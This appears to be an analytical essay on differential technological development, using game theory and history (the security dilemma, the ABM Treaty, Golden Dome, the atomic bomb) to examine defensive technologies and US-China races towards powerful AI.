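A pure weakest-link good gives states a better incentive to contribute than a sum good does. Suppose five states share a common level of protection equal to the lowest level among them, and each state gains 2 for every unit of common protection and pays 1 for every unit of its own. If four are at level 9, the fifth can rise from 2 to 9 at a cost of 7 and gain 14, so it wants to match them. With a sum good, where protection is the total of all contributions, a state might have no such incentive. If each unit cost the contributor 1 and gave every state 0.5, the five states together would gain 2.5 from each unit, but the contributor would lose 0.5 on balance and so would prefer to contribute nothing.

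Laboratory evidence supports the distinction. In *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989) predicted that free riding would be lowest with weakest-link goods and highest with best-shot goods, where only the largest contribution counts and each player would prefer that someone else make it. Their experiments, in which players moved in turn, strongly confirmed the prediction.

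States that are willing to match others' defences may be unwilling to raise their own first. If all five states are at level 2, one that rises to 9 alone spends 7 and gains nothing, so they can remain at 2 even though all would prefer 9. Uncertainty about the others makes this worse. In *Voluntary Provision of Public Goods with Private Information*, Barbieri and Malueg analyse a weakest-link good whose contributors know only their own costs, and find several possible equilibria, all of them inefficient. Joint action can reassure each side that its effort will not be wasted. Pakistan and Afghanistan vaccinated children at the same time in November 2026, according to Arab News' *Pakistan reports ninth polio case of 2026 as vaccination drive continues* (2026).

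Reassurance does not help a state that cannot afford to match the others' protection. If the fifth state's costs are 3 per unit instead of 1, raising its protection from 2 to 9 would cost it 21 for a gain of 14, and it will refuse. The other four would gain 56 between them, so they could pay it a little over 7 and still be far better off. Foreign donors to the smallpox campaign were in a similar position. Each of the four would prefer that the other three paid, so the free riding that the weakest-link rule discourages in protection can return in the financing.

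Vaccination and software repairs mainly protect whoever adopts them, so a government that can afford them has reason to go ahead even if its neighbours never do. DNA screening does much less to protect the country that adopts it, because a pathogen made with DNA from a foreign supplier that does not screen orders can still reach a country whose own suppliers check every order.

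## Can one state's defence make another less safe?

Russia and China object to the missile shield that the United States is building, even though an interceptor can only destroy a missile that someone else has fired. They worry about what the United States might do if it no longer feared retaliation. By contrast, no government objects when a neighbour vaccinates its children or repairs its software.

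In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, the political scientist Robert Jervis (1978) explained that many of the steps a state takes to protect itself make others less safe, even when all of them want only security. He called this the security dilemma. A householder can put bars on the windows without threatening the neighbours. But before the First World War, Britain needed a navy large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, and a navy of that size could also raid other countries' coasts and cut off their trade. Germany had reason to feel threatened whatever Britain intended.

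### Jervis's four cases

The severity of the dilemma depends on whether offence or defence has the advantage, and on whether rivals can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. Offence has the advantage when it is easier to destroy an enemy's army and take its land than to hold one's own. These two conditions give four cases, which the last column applies to DTD.

| Advantage | Can rivals tell defence from offence? | Jervis's verdict | Can a state build defences without consent? |
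|---|---|---|---|
| Offence | No | Doubly dangerous | Only at the risk of an arms race or a pre-emptive attack |
| Defence | No | A dilemma, but states' security needs may be compatible | Usually, because rivals need only a small response |
| Offence | Yes | No dilemma, but aggression is possible | Yes, though the defences may be too expensive or too weak |
| Defence | Yes | Doubly stable | Yes |

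A defensive advantage dampens arms races, even when states can't tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. Suppose one state adds 10 units of arms, and each state needs to add only half as much as its rival just did to feel safe again. The rival adds 5, the first state responds with 2.5, and the race dies out after about 20 units in total. If each response instead has to be 20 per cent larger than the increase before it, the states add 10, 12, 14.4 and so on without limit.

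Beliefs about whether attack or defence has the advantage matter as much as the technology. In 1914 Europe's leaders thought that whoever attacked first would win quickly, so they armed heavily and rushed to mobilise. But trenches and machine guns gave the defence an overwhelming advantage. Jervis thought that if governments had understood this, Europe would have been in the doubly stable case.

Defence can be hard to tell from offence. Jervis quotes the Spanish statesman Salvador de Madariaga, who said that a weapon is one or the other "according to which end of it you are looking at". Anti-aircraft missiles can only hit planes that come within range, yet Egypt could not have attacked Israel in 1973 without them. In 1936 the German foreign minister expected new fortifications in the west to let Germany act more freely in central Europe, because France could no longer march into Germany.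 Still, a state with only forts, fixed guns and a small army poses little threat to its neighbours.

### What a missile shield does to a rival

Nuclear weapons reverse the usual meanings of offence and defence. No state can reliably stop a large nuclear attack, so each relies on its ability to retaliate, which deters an attacker only while the attacker's cities are exposed. Jervis therefore classed city defences as mainly offensive, and his reasoning applies to passive measures such as shelters as well as to interceptors. Hardening a missile silo, by contrast, is purely defensive, because it helps a state retaliate without making a first strike easier.

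Suppose a state has 100 warheads and a first strike by its rival would destroy 80 of them. The 20 that survive could still devastate the rival, which should deter it. If the rival then builds a shield that stops 90 per cent of incoming warheads, only 2 of the 20 would get through. Real shields also have a limited number of interceptors, so the table includes a shield that can stop at most 18 warheads.

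| Warheads that reach the shield's owner | No shield | Stops 90 per cent | Stops at most 18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The other state attacks first with all 100 | 100 | 10 | 82 |
| The other state retaliates with its surviving 20 | 20 | 2 | 2 |

The limited shield does little against a full attack but would stop nearly all retaliation after a first strike, so it is most useful to the side that strikes first. Even if its owner has no plan to attack, the other state may fear that a future government might, and in a crisis that fear may lead it to fire its 100 warheads before it loses them.

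A rival can also respond to a missile shield by building more warheads. If a first strike would destroy 80 per cent of its force, however large, the rival needs 100 warheads to land 20 in retaliation when there is no shield, and 1,000 when a shield stops 90 per cent. An all-out attack with 1,000 warheads would then land 100 on the shield's owner, the same number as before the shield was built. If the shield stops only half, 500 would land. The rival has to plan for the best performance it thinks possible, so a shield that performs worse than that can leave its owner worse off than no shield at all.

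### From the 1972 treaty to Golden Dome

In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union dealt with this problem by agreeing to limit their defences against ballistic missiles, which in DTD terms meant delaying a protective technology. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty allowed each side two sites, one near its capital and one at a field of missile silos, with up to 100 interceptors at each. In 1974 they cut this to one site each.

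Ronald Reagan wanted to escape from this arrangement. Reason's *Trump's 'Golden Dome' Estimated To Cost $1.2 Trillion, New Report Reveals* (2026) reports that he announced the Strategic Defense Initiative in 1983 to protect the United States from a large nuclear attack, and that the Clinton administration ended it ten years and $30 billion later. The plan hindered diplomacy long before anyone knew whether it would work. At Reykjavik in October 1986, Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev discussed eliminating nuclear weapons altogether, but the talks broke down over the initiative, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi and Putin revive Reagan-Gorbachev nuclear pledge*. Reagan offered to share the technology, but Gorbachev did not believe him. The two countries still agreed the next year to eliminate a whole category of missiles.

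In December 2001 President George W. Bush announced that the United States would leave the 1972 treaty, arguing that it prevented the country from defending itself against terrorists and hostile smaller states. The withdrawal took effect in June 2002. Lamb and Grego (2026), in *The Golden Dome Proposal is Destabilizing and Dangerous*, note that in 2018 Vladimir Putin presented new delivery systems as a direct response to the withdrawal. Russia may have wanted these weapons anyway, and Putin had an interest in blaming the United States for them, but weapons designed to evade missile defences would be much less useful if there were none.

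Golden Dome, the current US missile defence programme, began with an executive order in January 2025 that called for defence against missiles from every kind of adversary, including Russia and China. The first stage of the Pentagon's plan, due by 2028, is more modest. It will concentrate on attacks by smaller hostile states and surprise attacks on US leaders, according to Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026). A second stage, due by 2035, would use newer technology. According to MeriTalk's *CBO Estimates Golden Dome Could Cost $1.2 Trillion Over 20 Years*, contractors will begin flight tests of space-based interceptors in 2027, but the programme's head, General Michael Guetlein, has told Congress that the Space Force will not produce them if they prove unaffordable.

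China objected to the plan at once. TRT World's *China reckons US 'Golden Dome' plan risks space militarisation* quotes a Chinese spokeswoman who saw "clear offensive implications" in it in May 2025, while the Kremlin called it a "sovereign matter" for the United States. Russia's tone had hardened by May 2026, when it joined China in calling the shield an "obvious threat to strategic stability", as reported in Reuters' *Russia and China scold the United States over 'Golden Dome' plans*. New START, the treaty that limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, had expired that February, so Russia is free to put more warheads on its existing missiles.

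On 19 November 2026 the presidents of China, Russia and the United States met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Their statement set out no steps towards limits on arsenals, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). The text, reproduced in Sputnik's *Trump, Putin, Xi Discussed International Situation, Strategic Stability* (2026), does not mention missile defence.

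### The case for a shield

Supporters of missile defence reply that relying on the threat of retaliation leaves whole populations exposed indefinitely. Reagan suggested in 1983 that it would be better to save lives than to avenge them. The threat of retaliation cannot stop a missile launched by accident, and it may not deter a leader who expects to lose power or die anyway.

A shield may also be too small to threaten a great power. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) modelled a system based on the executive order, with 7,800 satellites carrying interceptors. The CBO found that this system could fully engage a North Korean attack but a full-scale Russian or Chinese attack could overwhelm it, according to the Spokesman-Review's *US budget watchdog estimates Golden Dome will cost $1.2 trillion*.

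This is a good argument in Russia's case. A shield that stops 18 warheads matters a great deal to a state that would have 20 left after a first strike, but a state with 200 left could still land 182. China has far fewer warheads than Russia, which may be one reason it objected sooner. The CBO's finding about a full-scale attack also does not settle whether the shield could stop retaliation, because Russia or China would be retaliating after losing most of its missiles. The CBO called the strategic consequences "unclear", according to Mother Jones' *Trump's Golden Dome would cost $1.2 trillion* (2026).

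A limited missile defence reassures rivals only if they expect it to stay limited. Lamb and Grego argue that rivals will respond to what the system might become, and a programme with a vast budget and an order to defeat every kind of missile gives them reason to expect more than a limited defence.

Supporters can also point out that China was expanding its arsenal anyway, so American restraint might not have prevented an arms race. Some see the shield as leverage. Cameron Chell, who runs the drone company Draganfly, calls it "an incredible bargaining chip" in Fox News' *Russia reportedly slams Trump’s Golden Dome as 'provocative'*. But a bargaining chip is useful only if its owner will trade it, and Reagan refused to trade away his missile defence programme at Reykjavik.

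### Is "defensive" a property of a technology?

Nielsen gives several examples beyond missile shields of technology that could count as either offensive or defensive. Nuclear missiles that can survive an attack and be used to retaliate would devastate another country, but their purpose is to discourage anyone from using nuclear weapons. Whether they are mainly offensive or defensive may depend on the owner's institutions and military doctrine, and on how easily it could use them to strike first.

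Vaccines look much safer, but a state could withhold one from an enemy. Nielsen mentions accounts of invaders who deliberately infected native populations with smallpox, relying on their own immunity. Bostrom warned against forms of geoengineering that would let individuals alter the climate, while others regard geoengineering as protection against climate change. The climate scientist Alan Robock has warned that it could disrupt the Indian monsoon, in which case a country trying to protect itself from heat might destroy another country's harvest.

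Nielsen reports that well-informed people often think the answer in such cases is obvious but disagree about what it is. He doubts that DTD is defined well enough to be a useful category, which matters because funders already use it to decide what to support. He does think some cases are clear, such as flame-retardant building materials and aircraft safety, which he counts as DTD. For less clear cases, he recommends regular reassessment by independent evaluators from diverse backgrounds.

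Nielsen's examples weaken DTD more as a way of labelling technologies than as a strategy. Whether a vaccine threatens anyone depends largely on who can get it, and a government can change that by publishing the formula or sharing the doses. Jervis likewise treated many weapons as offensive or defensive depending on geography and use. A funder therefore has to ask who will control a technology and what it will allow them to do, which is harder than classifying it as offensive or defensive.

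### When a little more defence makes things worse

A shift towards defence can also do harm when everyone understands it correctly. Bressler, Trager and Dafoe, in *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, model two equal states that choose how much to spend on arms and whether to attack. They find that the states' welfare is U-shaped as offence gains the advantage:

- When defence is very strong, attacks rarely succeed, so peace is cheap and both states do best.
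- As offence gains ground, each state has to spend more on arms to deter the other, and eventually war breaks out. Welfare is lowest in this middle range, where arms spending is heavy and wars are long and destructive.
- When offence is very strong, war is likely but tends to be short and decisive. The winner then has no rival left to arm against.

The payoffs in the simplest version of the model show why peace is more fragile when arms are expensive. Suppose each state has an income of 1 a year and the two share disputed benefits worth 0.4. A conqueror would get all of those benefits and an extra 0.5 of income a year, at a continuing cost of 0.3, and the loser would get nothing. Each state values next year's payoffs at 90 per cent of this year's. If arms take 10 per cent of income, attacking pays only when the attacker's chance of winning is above about 70 per cent. If arms take 30 per cent,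 the threshold falls to about 57 per cent, because victory would end the need for an army and so save the winner more.

This is a problem for DTD, because a world where offence is very strong may have to pass through the worst part of the curve before it becomes safe. Ancient China may be an example. Sandberg suggests that the Mohists, a school of thinkers in the Warring States era, may have made the earliest attempt at DTD when they taught besieged cities how to defend themselves. Bressler and colleagues observe that the wars ended only after better siege technology helped one state, Qin, conquer all the others in nine years. The model implies that the Mohists may have prolonged the wars they wanted to prevent.

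Bressler and colleagues are cautious about their result. States still do best when defence is very strong, and governments have often started wars that they expected to be short but that lasted for years, as Iraq did when it invaded Iran in 1980. The model also makes strong offence tolerable by assuming that quick wars do little damage. A nuclear war or an engineered pandemic could be quick and ruinous, so the model gives little reason to prefer strong offence in the fields where people most often recommend DTD. The concern the model raises about half-effective defences still applies, for example to the missile shield that prompts a rival to build 900 more warheads.

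### Which defences need agreement?

Sandberg accepts that DTD will fail in "(perceived or actual) zero-sum situations", where one side's gain is the other's loss. Nuclear deterrence is close to this, because each state's safety depends on its rival's vulnerability. Most dangers that DTD addresses don't have this feature. Sandberg's clearest example is encryption that can withstand quantum computers, which may eventually break nearly all the encryption in use today. A state that adopts it makes foreign spying harder but gains no new way to attack anyone, and every other state can adopt it too.

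One test is to ask what would happen if both sides had the defence. If both have a vaccine, neither can use the disease against the other. Suppose instead that two rivals have 100 warheads each, and that both have shields that stop 90 per cent of the warheads aimed at their cities but don't cover their missile silos. A first strike on the silos would still destroy 80 warheads, and only 2 of the remaining 20 would get through in return, so both states would be less safe than with no shields. If the shields also covered the silos, a first strike would destroy only about 8 warheads, and about 9 of the other 92 would get through, which is a much stronger deterrent. Hardening the silos passes the test without any shield, because if it cuts the losses from a first strike from 80 warheads to 40, each side keeps 60 to retaliate with and neither gains from attacking.

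The missile case therefore suggests that agreement matters most for defences that weaken a rival's ability to retaliate, rather than for all defences. Even there, a state can act alone, such as by protecting its silos instead of its cities. The 1972 treaty restricted only defences against long-range missiles and left both countries free to harden silos and build submarines.

Some biological defences can make other states less safe, while others do not. A country can vaccinate its population against measles without alarming its rivals. But if it secretly vaccinated its army against a disease that was not yet circulating, they would have good reason to suspect that it was planning an attack.

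## Why would states race towards a technology they all consider dangerous?

Fear of a rival can lead a government to develop a technology that it thinks might kill its own people. During the Second World War, the physicist Edward Teller worried that an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. The Manhattan Project's calculations suggested this was very unlikely, but Teller and others were still uneasy at the first test in July 1945. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, attribute the American decision to continue partly to uncertainty about Germany's progress. Albert Einstein later said that he "would have done nothing for the bomb" if he had known the Germans would fail.

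### One game at two levels of risk

Suppose two equally capable states can each race to develop a powerful technology or hold back. If both hold back, each gets 6. If only one races, it wins and gets 10, and the other gets 0. If both race, each has an even chance of winning and so expects 5. Any race may also end in catastrophe, which leaves both states with −20, whoever caused it.

Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 10 per cent if one state races and 15 per cent if both do. A state that races alone expects a payoff of (0.9 × 10) − (0.1 × 20), or 7. Its rival, which does not race, expects −2 because it wins nothing and shares the risk. If both race, each expects (0.85 × 5) − (0.15 × 20), or 1.25. In the second row of the table, the risks are doubled.

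| Chance of catastrophe (one races / both race) | Both restrain | Race alone | Restrain alone | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% / 15% | 6 | 7 | −2 | 1.25 |
| 20% / 30% | 6 | 4 | −4 | −2.5 |

At the lower risks, each state does better by racing, whatever its rival does. A state that races gets 7 instead of 6 if its rival holds back, and 1.25 instead of −2 if its rival races. Both therefore race and get 1.25, when each would have got 6 if both had held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, after a story in which two prisoners can each get a shorter sentence by informing on the other, whatever the other does. Both inform, and both spend longer in prison than if they had kept quiet.

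At the higher risks, a state whose rival holds back gets 6 by doing the same and only 4 by racing, so it has no reason to exploit the rival's restraint. If its rival races, it still prefers to race, because −2.5 is better than −4. This is a stag hunt, a game that Jervis traces to Rousseau. A group of hunters can catch a stag if they all stay at their posts, but if one leaves to chase a rabbit, the others get nothing. Every hunter prefers a share of the stag to a rabbit, but one may still leave because he suspects that another is about to. If he voices that suspicion, the others become more likely to leave too.

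A state is tempted to race alone only if the chance of catastrophe when one state races, *p*, is below about 13 per cent. Its expected payoff from racing alone is 10(1 − *p*) − 20*p*, or 10 − 30*p*. At 13 per cent, this falls to about 6, the payoff when neither state races.

Governments do not always consider every outcome. Jervis quotes a 1903 British army memorandum about building railways near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. The memorandum compared what would happen if Britain built one alone, if Russia did, and if both did, and it favoured building. It did not mention the possibility that neither would build.

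### How much trust a stag hunt needs

Even when the risk is high enough to remove the temptation, a state needs some confidence in its rival before it restrains. Suppose that the risks are 20 and 30 per cent, and that a state thinks its rival will restrain with probability *t*. Restraint is the better choice if

6*t* − 4(1 − *t*) > 4*t* − 2.5(1 − *t*)

which is true when *t* is above 43 per cent. The next table repeats the calculation for other levels of risk, assuming that a race between both states is always one and a half times as dangerous as a race by one.

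| Risk if one races | Payoff from racing alone | Confidence needed for restraint |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7 | No amount is enough |
| 15% | 5.5 | 83% |
| 20% | 4 | 43% |
| 25% | 2.5 | 15% |
| 30% | 1 | None |

Just above the threshold, a state should hold back only if it is almost sure that its rival will too. Above about 29 per cent, it should hold back even if it knows that its rival will race, because the danger added by joining in would outweigh the chance of winning.

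A state's choice also depends on how much harm it would suffer if it alone held back. Jervis thought that fear of being exploited drives the security dilemma more than anything else, and that states which can survive being cheated can wait to see what others do. Opponents of a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb argued that the United States had enough of a margin to be safe even if the Soviet Union took the lead, while supporters thought that a Soviet lead would almost certainly mean catastrophe.

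If protective technology raises the loser's payoff in the two-state game from 0 to 2, then at risks of 20 and 30 per cent, the confidence a state needs before it restrains itself falls from 43 to 23 per cent. Speeding up protective technology can therefore make it easier to delay dangerous technology, provided that the protection does not also threaten the rival, as a missile shield may.

### When states disagree about the risk

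Suppose that one state puts the risks at 20 and 30 per cent and the other puts them at 10 and 15. The less worried state will race whatever the other does. The more worried state then expects a payoff of −4 if it holds back and −2.5 if it races, so it races too, even though it believes this carries a 30 per cent chance of ruin for both. Each state would do better if both held back than if both raced, so both could gain from a treaty that neither could break. But the less worried state would want to break any treaty that it could.

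A false belief about a rival's views can have the same effect. Suppose both states put the risks at 20 and 30 per cent, but each thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that the other puts them at 10 and 15. Each is then at most 40 per cent confident that the other will hold back. Each would need to be 43 per cent confident to hold back itself, so both race.

The United States and China may be in this position over AI. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for the world to slow AI development until people understand the risks better, and Sam Altman and Elon Musk supported the idea. Chan (2026), in *China is scared of AI*, argues that Chinese policymakers worry more about political and social harms, such as false videos of leaders or chatbots that make children dependent on them. Chinese companies have less computing power and think rapid self-improvement by AI is still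 far off, so they see little reason to slow down. But Chan finds some shared concern about cyberattacks and runaway systems.

In September 2026 the US and Chinese governments agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and set up a channel for reporting incidents. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) points out that these measures don't restrain development and include no way to verify or enforce restraint. They could still help in a stag hunt, where each state's choice depends on what it expects the other to do. In a prisoner's dilemma, a state would race even if it were certain its rival would hold back, so talks would help only if they changed its view of the risk or led to something binding.

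States can also disagree about who would win. A leading state that sees an 80 per cent chance of winning a mutual race, and only a 5 per cent risk of disaster from it, has an expected value of 6.6 from racing. It would reject even a perfectly enforced treaty worth 6 to it.

A state that is behind has a different reason to reject a pause, which may preserve its rival's lead. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China will not accept an agreement that keeps it permanently in second place. If mutual restraint is worth 8 to the leader and 4 to the laggard, instead of 6 to each, the leader is tempted to race alone only when the risk is below about 7 per cent, but the laggard is tempted at any risk below 20 per cent.

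### Races in which states choose how careful to be

The two-state game gives each government only two choices, but a government that races can also choose how many precautions to take. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this decision for teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *μ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

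A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival wins safely, where *e* is the enmity between teams. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster. On this scale the two-state game has an enmity of one third, because a state's payoff is 10 points lower for losing than for winning, and 30 points lower for a catastrophe.

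If *n* teams compete and none knows any team's capability, including its own, the chance of disaster is

1 − *μ*/(*en*)

or zero if *μ* is at least *en*. Enmity and extra teams make the race more dangerous. A larger *μ* makes it safer, because skill then decides most races and a team gains little by cutting corners.

The most surprising result concerns information. The formulas in *Racing to the Precipice* give these chances of disaster when *μ* is 2:

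| Race | Teams know nothing about capability | Each knows only its own | All know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

A team that learns it is weak has a reason to take risks. When teams know each other's capabilities, the danger comes from close races, because the leader cuts its precautions to stay ahead of the team in second place. If the leader is ahead by 0.3 in capability and enmity is 1, it chooses a safety level of 0.3, accepting a 70 per cent chance of disaster. The runner-up could match the leader's score only by taking no precautions, which would make disaster certain.

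Some of these patterns have exceptions. Public knowledge can be safer than private knowledge when both enmity and *μ* are low. Adding teams can also reduce the danger when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a lot, because a weak and reckless team is then less likely to win.

Armstrong and colleagues suggest steering research towards approaches in which recklessness brings little advantage, which amounts to differential technological development within a single field. They also recommend merging teams and building trust between them. Their model cannot show whether teams would agree to stop, because every team in it has to compete and chooses its precautions only once. It also leaves out governments that would prefer a disaster to a rival's success, and it assumes that luck plays no part in who wins.

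### How luck and secrecy change the danger

Emery-Xu and colleagues added luck to this model in a race between two states. A state's performance is again its capability minus its safety, but the one that performs better no longer wins for certain. With performances *k*₁ and *k*₂, the first state wins with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−*m*(*k*₁ − *k*₂)))

where e is the mathematical constant, about 2.72, and *m* measures how decisive the race is. If one state is ahead by 0.1, it wins about 52 per cent of the time when *m* is 1, 62 per cent when *m* is 5 and 88 per cent when *m* is 20.

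Decisive races are usually more dangerous, because a small sacrifice of safety greatly increases a state's chance of winning. Decisiveness also determines whether openness helps. When decisiveness is low, the race is safer if both states' capabilities are public than if each state knows only its own, mainly because a state that sees it is far behind competes less hard. Public knowledge makes a highly decisive race more dangerous, because two states that learn they are close sacrifice safety to get ahead. In one worked example, openness becomes harmful at a decisiveness of *m* = 6, when a lead of 0.1 gives a 65 per cent chance of winning.

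Emery-Xu and colleagues find the same pattern in the history of the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet scientists were still publishing important results. By 1942 the American government could forecast fairly accurately how long it would take to build a bomb, and it eventually spent 0.4 per cent of national income on the Manhattan Project. This suggests that restraint may be easiest early, when nobody knows whether extra effort will produce results. But governments may also have little evidence of danger at that stage.

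The missile race of the 1950s shows how secrecy can backfire. In 1957 Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", apparently hoping the Americans would give up. American officials, who could not check the claim, believed they were behind and built missiles faster. By 1961 they had learned that the Soviet Union had 4 long-range missiles and the United States had 40, but by 1965 the United States had produced more than 1,000.

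The Soviet Union launched Sputnik publicly in October 1957, and the United States, which turned out to be close behind, hurried to launch a satellite less than four months later. South Africa, by contrast, built six nuclear weapons in secret without setting off a race with its rivals. These cases fit the model but do little to test it, since each represents a different combination of secrecy and the gap between the rivals' progress. The missile race also risked war more than an accident during development.

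The danger grows further if the losing state's work can also cause a disaster, for example because both states run risky tests. When neither state knows its capability, enmity is 0.9 and the two states' precautions count equally, each state chooses 55 per cent as much safety as it would if only the winner's precautions mattered. This is because each state bears the full burden of its own precautions but shares the benefit with its rival.

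The model assumes that budgets and the decisiveness of the race are fixed, and that both states know how decisive it is. Neither state can stay out of the race, spy on the other, choose what to reveal or make an agreement. A government that wrongly believed a small lead would settle everything would take more risk than the facts justified. Emery-Xu and colleagues therefore warn against exaggerated claims of rapid, certain progress.

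### When safer technology makes a race more dangerous

Making a dangerous technology safer, seemingly the least controversial part of DTD, can do harm in the two-state game. Suppose that researchers halve the risk of catastrophe, from 20 to 10 per cent if one state races and from 30 to 15 per cent if both do. The payoff from racing alone then rises from 4 to 7. Two states that had trusted each other enough to hold back now both race, and the chance of catastrophe rises from zero to 15 per cent. If the two states were already racing, the same research would cut the chance from 30 to 15 per cent.

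Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) studied this effect in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, using a race that lasts many rounds. In each round, two states may learn more about a technology, and each decides whether to deploy it or wait. There are three levels of knowledge. At the first level, the only version a state can deploy is the most capable one it knows how to build. At the second, it can deploy either the most capable version it knows how to build or a weaker one that it understands better. Deploying the most capable version increases a state's chance of winning, but also the risk of a disaster, which would hurt its rival as well. At the third level, the technology is safe. A disaster is always worse for a state than losing.

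In one of their examples enmity is 0.3, about the same as in the two-state game, and one state starts ahead of the other:

- If deploying the most capable version carries less than about a 17 per cent risk of disaster, both states always deploy it.
- If the risk is between 17 and 20 per cent, the laggard waits until it catches up.
- Above 20 per cent, the leader waits too, and if the laggard catches up, both deploy only the weaker version.

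Research that reduced the risk from 21 per cent to just under 17 would make a disaster more likely over the whole race. Further improvements would reduce the danger, because both states would already be using the riskiest version and could not respond by taking more risk.

Stafford and colleagues suggest that autonomous weapons could follow this course. Major military powers have held back from fully autonomous robotic weapons, partly for fear that mistakes would kill civilians or escalate a crisis, and a partial improvement in reliability might persuade them to go ahead. Researchers could wait to share results until they have made a weapon much safer. They could also try to make a less powerful version safer, so that states choose it instead. Such a version is close to what Sandbrink and colleagues call a substitute technology.

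The model's other main result is that helping a state that is behind can either reduce or increase the risk. If enmity is high and the laggard's technology is good enough to give it a fair chance of winning, it may gamble on deploying early, and catching up makes it more careful. If enmity is only moderate or its technology is poor, the laggard waits, and catching up makes the race more dangerous. More enmity, by contrast, never makes the race safer in this model.

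These results assume that states settle on the least dangerous stable outcome at each level of risk, but real states might settle on a worse one. Stafford and colleagues also fix the speed of research, so neither state can speed up by spending more. Their main findings still hold when there are three racers, when a disaster harms only the state that causes it, and when the third level of knowledge is no longer safe. They expect safety research to help where enmity is so high that states will deploy their most powerful weapons anyway, and they do not conclude that it is generally harmful.

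### Is the AI race a prisoner's dilemma?

Opponents of a pause in AI development usually describe the contest between the United States and China as a prisoner's dilemma. The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank in Washington, has argued that a moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China". *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the race to build AI with general human-level abilities, and begins with a prisoner's dilemma played once. Both countries would grow fastest by cooperating, but each sabotages the other.

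Martin and Kelly argued the opposite in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* (November 2026), concluding that mutual restraint in developing the most advanced AI is the rational choice for each country. Babic and Wong (2026) likewise call the competition a stag hunt, in which part of the prize is avoiding dangerous mistakes, such as overestimating the other side's threat and escalating in response.

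The dispute is over the payoff a country gets from racing while its rival holds back. If that payoff is higher than the payoff from mutual restraint, say 7 against 6, the race is a prisoner's dilemma. If it is lower, say 4 against 6, each country does best to hold back as long as the other does. If the contest is played only once, Martin and Kelly's conclusion requires the lower payoff. If it is repeated, countries could also sustain restraint in a prisoner's dilemma, provided each could detect cheating and respond in time.

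This payoff depends on the probability of catastrophe, the loss it would cause and the value of winning. In the two-state game, where winning is worth 10 and catastrophe means a loss of 20, racing alone stops being worthwhile at a risk of 13 per cent. If winning is worth 20, the threshold rises to 35 per cent. If instead the loss from catastrophe is 100, the threshold falls below 4 per cent. Two governments could therefore agree that the risk is 10 per cent and still disagree about whether racing alone is worthwhile, and so about which game they are playing.

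*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that each decide whether to pause or to race towards superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at almost everything. Racing carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe, a figure loosely based on surveys of researchers. The model focuses on how much losing control of the AI would harm a state, which can be more than the state would gain by winning. When the harm is low enough, both states race. At higher levels they face a stag hunt, in which each prefers to pause if the other pauses and to race if the other races. At still higher levels, both prefer to pause. When one state is well ahead, there is also a range in which the leader pauses and the laggard races.

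A pause is easier to sustain when the winner would gain a smaller advantage, or when there is moderate uncertainty about whether anyone can build superintelligence at all. But a pause depends on how much risk governments perceive, and *The Selfish Moratorium*, by KU Leuven's Chair Ethics and AI, concedes that current investment and rhetoric suggest the major powers still expect to gain more than they risk. It argues that this may change because experts and the public are growing more concerned, but public concern does not show how a government would value a decisive lead over a rival.

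Root's results suggest the same conclusion. In that model, powerful new weapons and the possibility of a pre-emptive strike make competition worse, but adding the accumulated risks of misuse and loss of control could create conditions for cooperation. Root and the supporters of restraint differ here less about game theory than about the size of the shared danger.

Some of the confusion may come from treating developing a technology and using it as one decision. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* illustrates the difference with nuclear weapons. Suppose that building them costs a state 1, and that a state which gets them first can take 2 from its rival. A state then gets 1 if only it builds them, 0 if neither state does, −1 if both do and −2 if only its rival does, which is a prisoner's dilemma. Using them when both sides can retaliate is closer to a stag hunt, since each prefers peace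 as long as the other keeps it. Similarly, a government that wants the most capable AI systems as a deterrent might face a prisoner's dilemma in building them, even if both sides would be foolish to deploy them carelessly.

It is also unclear whether a close race helps or hinders restraint. Goldstein and Salib, writing in Lawfare in 2025, argue that a truce makes more sense the closer the contest is, because both powers could then obtain transformative AI at about the same time and keep the existing balance. Roussel and colleagues find that both states are most likely to race when they are almost level, because a little corner-cutting could decide the outcome. Both arguments can be right, since a close race increases what each side could gain from an agreement as well as what it could gain by breaking one.

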